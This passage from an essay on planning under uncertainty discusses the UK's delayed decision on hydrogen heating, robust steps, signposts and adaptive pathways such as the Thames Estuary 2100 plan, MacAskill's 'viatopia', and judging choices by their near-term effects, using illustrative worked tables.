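The government therefore kept waiting after cancelling most of the work that was supposed to make waiting worthwhile. The cancellations did show that residents may refuse hydrogen and that supplies are hard to secure. But a village trial could not have settled the largest doubt, which was what hydrogen would cost if millions of homes used it. The National Audit Office's *Decarbonising home heating* (2024) noted that the department had dropped a trial meant to support its decision, and advised it not to continue the hydrogen work for longer than an informed decision required.

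By then the likely answer was fairly clear. In October 2023 the government's infrastructure adviser, the National Infrastructure Commission, had found no public policy case for heating buildings with hydrogen (*Technical annex*, 2023). In the earlier example, if A had only a 5% chance of paying 100, learning its result would be worth 3 instead of 20. More evidence on hydrogen had likewise become less valuable because it was less likely to change the decision.

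Ministers kept postponing the decision anyway. In December 2024 a new government promised to consult on it in 2025. The UK government's *Warm Homes Plan*, published in January 2026, promised only to consult "in due course", and expected any role for hydrogen to come later and probably be limited. In March the government reported that the safety regulator had finished assessing the evidence. In November the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK's clean electrification roadmap* (2026) set out a path to homes heated by clean electricity. Late that month, Joule Post's *Your Hydrogen-Ready Boiler Still Burns Gas Today and May Never Switch* (2026) found that the government had not approved converting the gas network and that no street had a conversion date. In practice ministers have chosen heat pumps and heat networks, but they still haven't formally ruled hydrogen out.

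This delay also harms other people. Parallel Parliament's *Hydrogen Energy* (2024), a record of a House of Lords debate, includes the case of a heat battery maker that postponed a decision about a factory. E3G, a think tank that campaigns for a faster move away from gas, warns in *Decisions on UK hydrogen heat* about spending on gas pipes that nobody will need. Households also buy well over a million gas boilers a year, and some buyers perhaps hope to run them on hydrogen. It is hard to say how much of this the missing decision caused, because the government subsidised heat pumps throughout, and expensive electricity has probably put off more buyers than the prospect of hydrogen has.

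Ministers also considered making households pay to keep the choice open. In December 2022 they were still thinking of requiring every new gas boiler sold to homes from 2026 to be convertible to hydrogen, according to The Conversation's *UK ban on boilers in new homes rules out hydrogen*. Suppose this had added £50 to the price of a boiler and would save its owner £1,000 if hydrogen arrived while the boiler still worked. The rule would then save households money on average only if the chance of that was above 5%. Manufacturers said conversion takes less than an hour, but Joule Post explains that a gas network has to convert street by street, so a household can't use the option it has paid for until the network switches its street to hydrogen.

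### Steps that work either way

A robust step is an action that does acceptably well under several futures or targets. While hydrogen's role was undecided, ministers could still support heating that made sense with or without it. The UK government describes heat networks as "low-regrets" because replacing one central heat source is simpler than replacing the equipment in every building. It wants them to supply 7% of England's heat demand by 2035 and expects them to provide a fifth of all heat by 2050.

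Robust steps usually cost something compared with the best choice for any one future. Take the three futures that the council's planner described, with some invented net benefits in millions of euros:

| Option | Town doubles | Most people work from home | Fuel becomes very expensive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider road | 60 | −30 | −20 | 3 |
| Tram | 50 | −40 | 40 | 17 |
| Bus lanes | 20 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

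Bus lanes are the only option that never loses money, but if the town doubles, they bring in €40 million less than the wider road would. If the council thinks the three futures are equally likely, the tram does slightly better on average. Choosing bus lanes makes sense if the council can't say how likely the futures are, or couldn't afford to lose €40 million on a tram.

A European project on fresh water, SCENES, looked for robust steps on a much larger scale. In each of ten river basins, about 15 to 20 people with an interest in the water met for three workshops. They first wrote detailed stories about four very different futures. Small groups then each took one of these futures as given and worked backwards from a goal for 2050. They compared their actions to find those that would work in all four futures. Joined-up legislation, monitoring, financial incentives, education and awareness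 campaigns came out as robust in several basins.

Van Vliet and Kok's *Backcasting as multi-scale governance tool* argues that an action effective in all four scenarios is likely to be effective in the actual future. That depends on whether the scenarios cover the ways the future could differ. An action such as "education" may seem effective in every scenario mainly because nobody has said who will teach what to whom.

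A separate SCENES panel, for Europe as a whole, shows this problem more clearly. In January 2010 about 35 people, half of them from the project, met in Paris for three days. One of the four groups had to work out how to reach a sustainable water supply in a Europe of global markets and growing water use. Another had to do so in a Europe that had closed its borders and aimed to be self-sufficient. In *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011) count 243 actions, milestones, obstacles and opportunities across the four groups. They and the participants drew 15 "robust elements" from these.

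Four of the 15 aren't steps: a lack of money, weak governance, the effects of climate change, and the difficulties of the EU's main water law. Some of the others are as broad as "economy" or "agriculture". The organisers looked for robust elements in three ways, and only awareness-raising turned up in all of them. Every group's plan included new technology, but the groups had very different technologies in mind. Kok and colleagues concede that none of the elements seems fully robust, because the plans differ on who should act, when, and who should pay.

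The groups weren't quite aiming at the same target either. Each accepted a sustainable water supply only as far as its own scenario allowed, for example once Europe's security or economic interests were safe. Of the 13 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 11 were satisfied with the scenarios but only 7 with the robust strategies. One complaint was that the strategies were too general.

### Forty-six people and two speeds of AI

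Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society, tried something similar with jobs. On 29 and 30 July 2026, it and the Windfall Trust held a meeting in Washington for 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They worked with two scenarios for 2030. In the "Slow" one, AI keeps improving, and people get fewer hours of work than they want or less steady earnings. In the "Fast" one, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that the participants had to find actions worth starting in 2026 under either scenario.

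Small groups revised a starter list of proposals and then voted on them. Among groups discussing the United States, the proposals with more support included taxes on wealth from AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance and much more training through community colleges and apprenticeships. Groups discussing the rest of the world favoured AI models trained on local data and worker protection rules for governments that buy AI.

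Some of this agreement was limited. Participants wanted to tax wealth from AI but didn't settle on a tax. Training was robust only in the American discussions, where participants gave it priority in both scenarios. Participants discussing the rest of the world mostly saw it as useful in the Slow scenario and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the Fast one.

Many participants also doubted that the solutions they had discussed were large enough for the Fast scenario. Any search for robust steps carries this risk. A programme big enough to replace the wages of millions of people would look wasteful if AI changed jobs only gradually, so a group that insists on steps suited to both futures will tend to drop it. The remaining steps may be sensible in both futures and still be far too small for the Fast scenario.

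One of the American proposals partly avoids this. Participants suggested extending existing programmes, such as Medicare, which provides health insurance, to build up services that don't depend on having a job. They preferred this to creating new programmes because the Fast scenario might not leave time to do so. An existing programme can stay small if little happens and grow quickly if a lot does. When the futures differ as much as these two, planners should probably look for steps they can expand quickly, and decide in advance when to expand them.

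### Changing course on a signal

Some groups at the workshop proposed doing this with trigger points that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Planners call such a trigger a signpost, an observable development, named in advance, that prompts a change of plan. Unlike a milestone, it doesn't have to be something the planner is trying to bring about. A set of adaptive pathways is a plan with several possible sequences of measures, in which signposts show when to move from one measure to the next.

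The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods. The Thames Barrier, a set of gates that close against high tides, has done this since the early 1980s. The agency didn't know how far the sea would rise by 2100, so it planned mainly for about 90 cm but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. A new barrier built for the extreme case could waste billions of pounds, while one built for 90 cm might be too low.

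So the agency worked out how much sea-level rise each option could cope with. The options included higher walls, land set aside to store flood water and a new barrier further downstream. The plan starts with measures that are useful in any case and leaves the choice of a long-term replacement for later. The agency monitors ten indicators, such as the sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier has to close. It also protects land that later options would need, much as the council does with its strip.

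A signpost has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 cm of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 20 years from decision to completion. The planner should decide when the remaining margin equals what the sea will rise in those 20 years:

| Sea-level rise per year | Rise during the 20 years of work | Decide after a rise of | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 8 cm | 52 cm | 130 |
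| 10 mm | 20 cm | 40 cm | 40 |
| 20 mm | 40 cm | 20 cm | 10 |
| 30 mm | 60 cm | 0 cm | Now |

If the rise is likely to speed up, a planner who uses today's rate will decide too late. She needs to use the fastest rate she considers plausible for the next 20 years. In the last row, she has no time to watch for a signal.

The Environment Agency has already changed its Thames plan once. After a ten-year review, it decided in 2023 that the walls upstream of the barrier must be higher by 2050, fifteen years earlier than planned. With higher walls, the barrier can stay open on more tides, which gives engineers time to maintain it. This shows that the agency uses its reviews, but it will take decades to find out whether its signals come early enough.

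The estuary also suits this approach unusually well. The sea rises slowly, gauges measure it every day, and one agency is responsible for acting. Job losses from AI could come much faster, and a rise in unemployment might have another cause, such as a recession. That false alarm would do little harm, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need insurance too. The more serious doubt is political. Some participants in Washington replied that governments have prepared for such problems only after a crisis forced them to. A trigger written into law is harder to ignore than a recommendation, but legislators would have to pass it before the crisis.

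Adaptive pathways can also drift away from the long-term goal. A catchment agency that responds sensibly to each drought may never check whether its responses will together give the region enough water in 2050. Van der Voorn makes a similar criticism of adaptive water management, in which managers adjust their measures in small steps as they learn. He thinks these small changes have proved insufficient, and sometimes counterproductive, against more extreme weather. He and his colleagues therefore combined backcasting with adaptive management and applied the combined method to Breede-Overberg, a coastal region of South Africa with its own catchment agency.

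A plan can use backcasting to set its direction and monitoring to correct its measures along the way. Suppose a water agency wants farms, towns and the river's estuary all to have enough water in 2050. It might begin by repairing leaks and charging more for water in dry months, and set a summer river flow below which it will start buying back farmers' water rights. If the flow falls below that level, the agency turns to buybacks but keeps the 2050 target. It reconsiders the target only if none of its remaining measures could still reach it. Britain's carbon budgets also combine a fixed target with regular correction, but ministers review them on a schedule rather than when a measurement crosses a set level.

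### A nearer target

When people disagree about the distant target itself, correcting the route to it doesn't help much, but they may still agree on an intermediate target. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes one for the whole of society in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He expects companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, and finds that almost nobody has described what should come after it. Viatopia is his term for a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future.

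He compares this situation to that of travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. A society could likewise aim for things that are useful whatever it later decides to want. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

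MacAskill rejects two other approaches. The first is utopianism, which aims at an ideal final society. He thinks every generation has been wrong about what that society would be, and he expects our descendants to find our own ideals abhorrent. The second is solving the most urgent problems one by one, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that people agree more easily about evils such as hunger and war than about an ideal society, and that they can learn from small reforms because they can see what went wrong and fix it. A government that rebuilds a whole society at once changes so much that it can't tell which change caused which result, and it is tempted to silence anyone who complains. Popper let reformers keep an ideal in mind, as long as they worked on present evils. MacAskill objects that the arrival of superintelligence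 would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to decide which come first. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time to make it safe.

It isn't clear that viatopia answers this question either. Its list includes both material abundance, which favors faster cures, and a low risk of catastrophe, which favors more caution. MacAskill also wants both to keep futures open and to make good institutions hard to overturn, and these aims conflict. To rank these goods, people would have to say how much each contributes to a near-best future, which may return them to the dispute they hoped to avoid.

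A nearer target can sometimes settle a present decision even when people disagree about the distant one, which partly answers the objection that it only moves the question. Suppose the town's residents can't agree whether they want a tram, a wider road or neither in 2050. They might still agree that in 2035 the strip should be free, the town should have little debt and someone should have counted its traffic properly. Each 2050 target has its own feasible set for 2035, and the nearer target is the overlap between those sets. That overlap is enough to reject selling the strip, without anyone compromising on 2050.

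But the overlap may be small or empty. If the tram has to be under construction by 2034, residents can't still choose freely between it and the road in 2035. Keeping every future open also keeps the bad ones open, and usually means not finishing anything.

A nearer target also helps less when a planner doesn't know what a choice will lead to. On the ten-step route to the tram, the chance of completing the first four steps is 41%, which sounds much better than 11% for all ten. But the other six steps remain, and the planner has assumed that someone who completes the first four will be well placed for the rest. People know from long experience that reaching high ground puts travellers in a good position to continue. Nobody has seen a society go through the arrival of superintelligence, so the claim that a particular halfway state leads to good futures is itself a long-range forecast.

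The objection is therefore about half right. People can use a nearer target to settle choices when they disagree about the destination but understand the routes. If nobody understands the routes, calling a decision "on track" for the nearer target mostly hides that ignorance.

### Judging a choice by its near-term merits

If the council has tried to find out, can't usefully wait and has no shared target to fall back on, it still has to vote. Often its best option is bracketing, which means setting 2050 aside and judging the choice on its effects over the next few years. The council can estimate those effects and check them later. If its estimates are wrong, the same councillors may still be in office to answer for them.

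The distant effects may still be large, so if two options are about equally good in the near term, the council should prefer the one it can more easily undo.

Judging every choice this way is risky because small effects can add up. Suppose each new shop asks for twenty parking spaces, and granting each request would raise the share of trips made by car by 0.05 percentage points. No single request matters to the target, and each has obvious benefits for the shop, but granting sixty would raise the share by three points. If a decision will recur, the council should test the rule it would follow each time, because the rule may clearly affect the target even though no single decision does.

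The council will face the decision about the car park at the edge of town only once. If the car park would shorten the queues in the centre at a reasonable price, the council can build it, preferably on rented land and with a removable surface.
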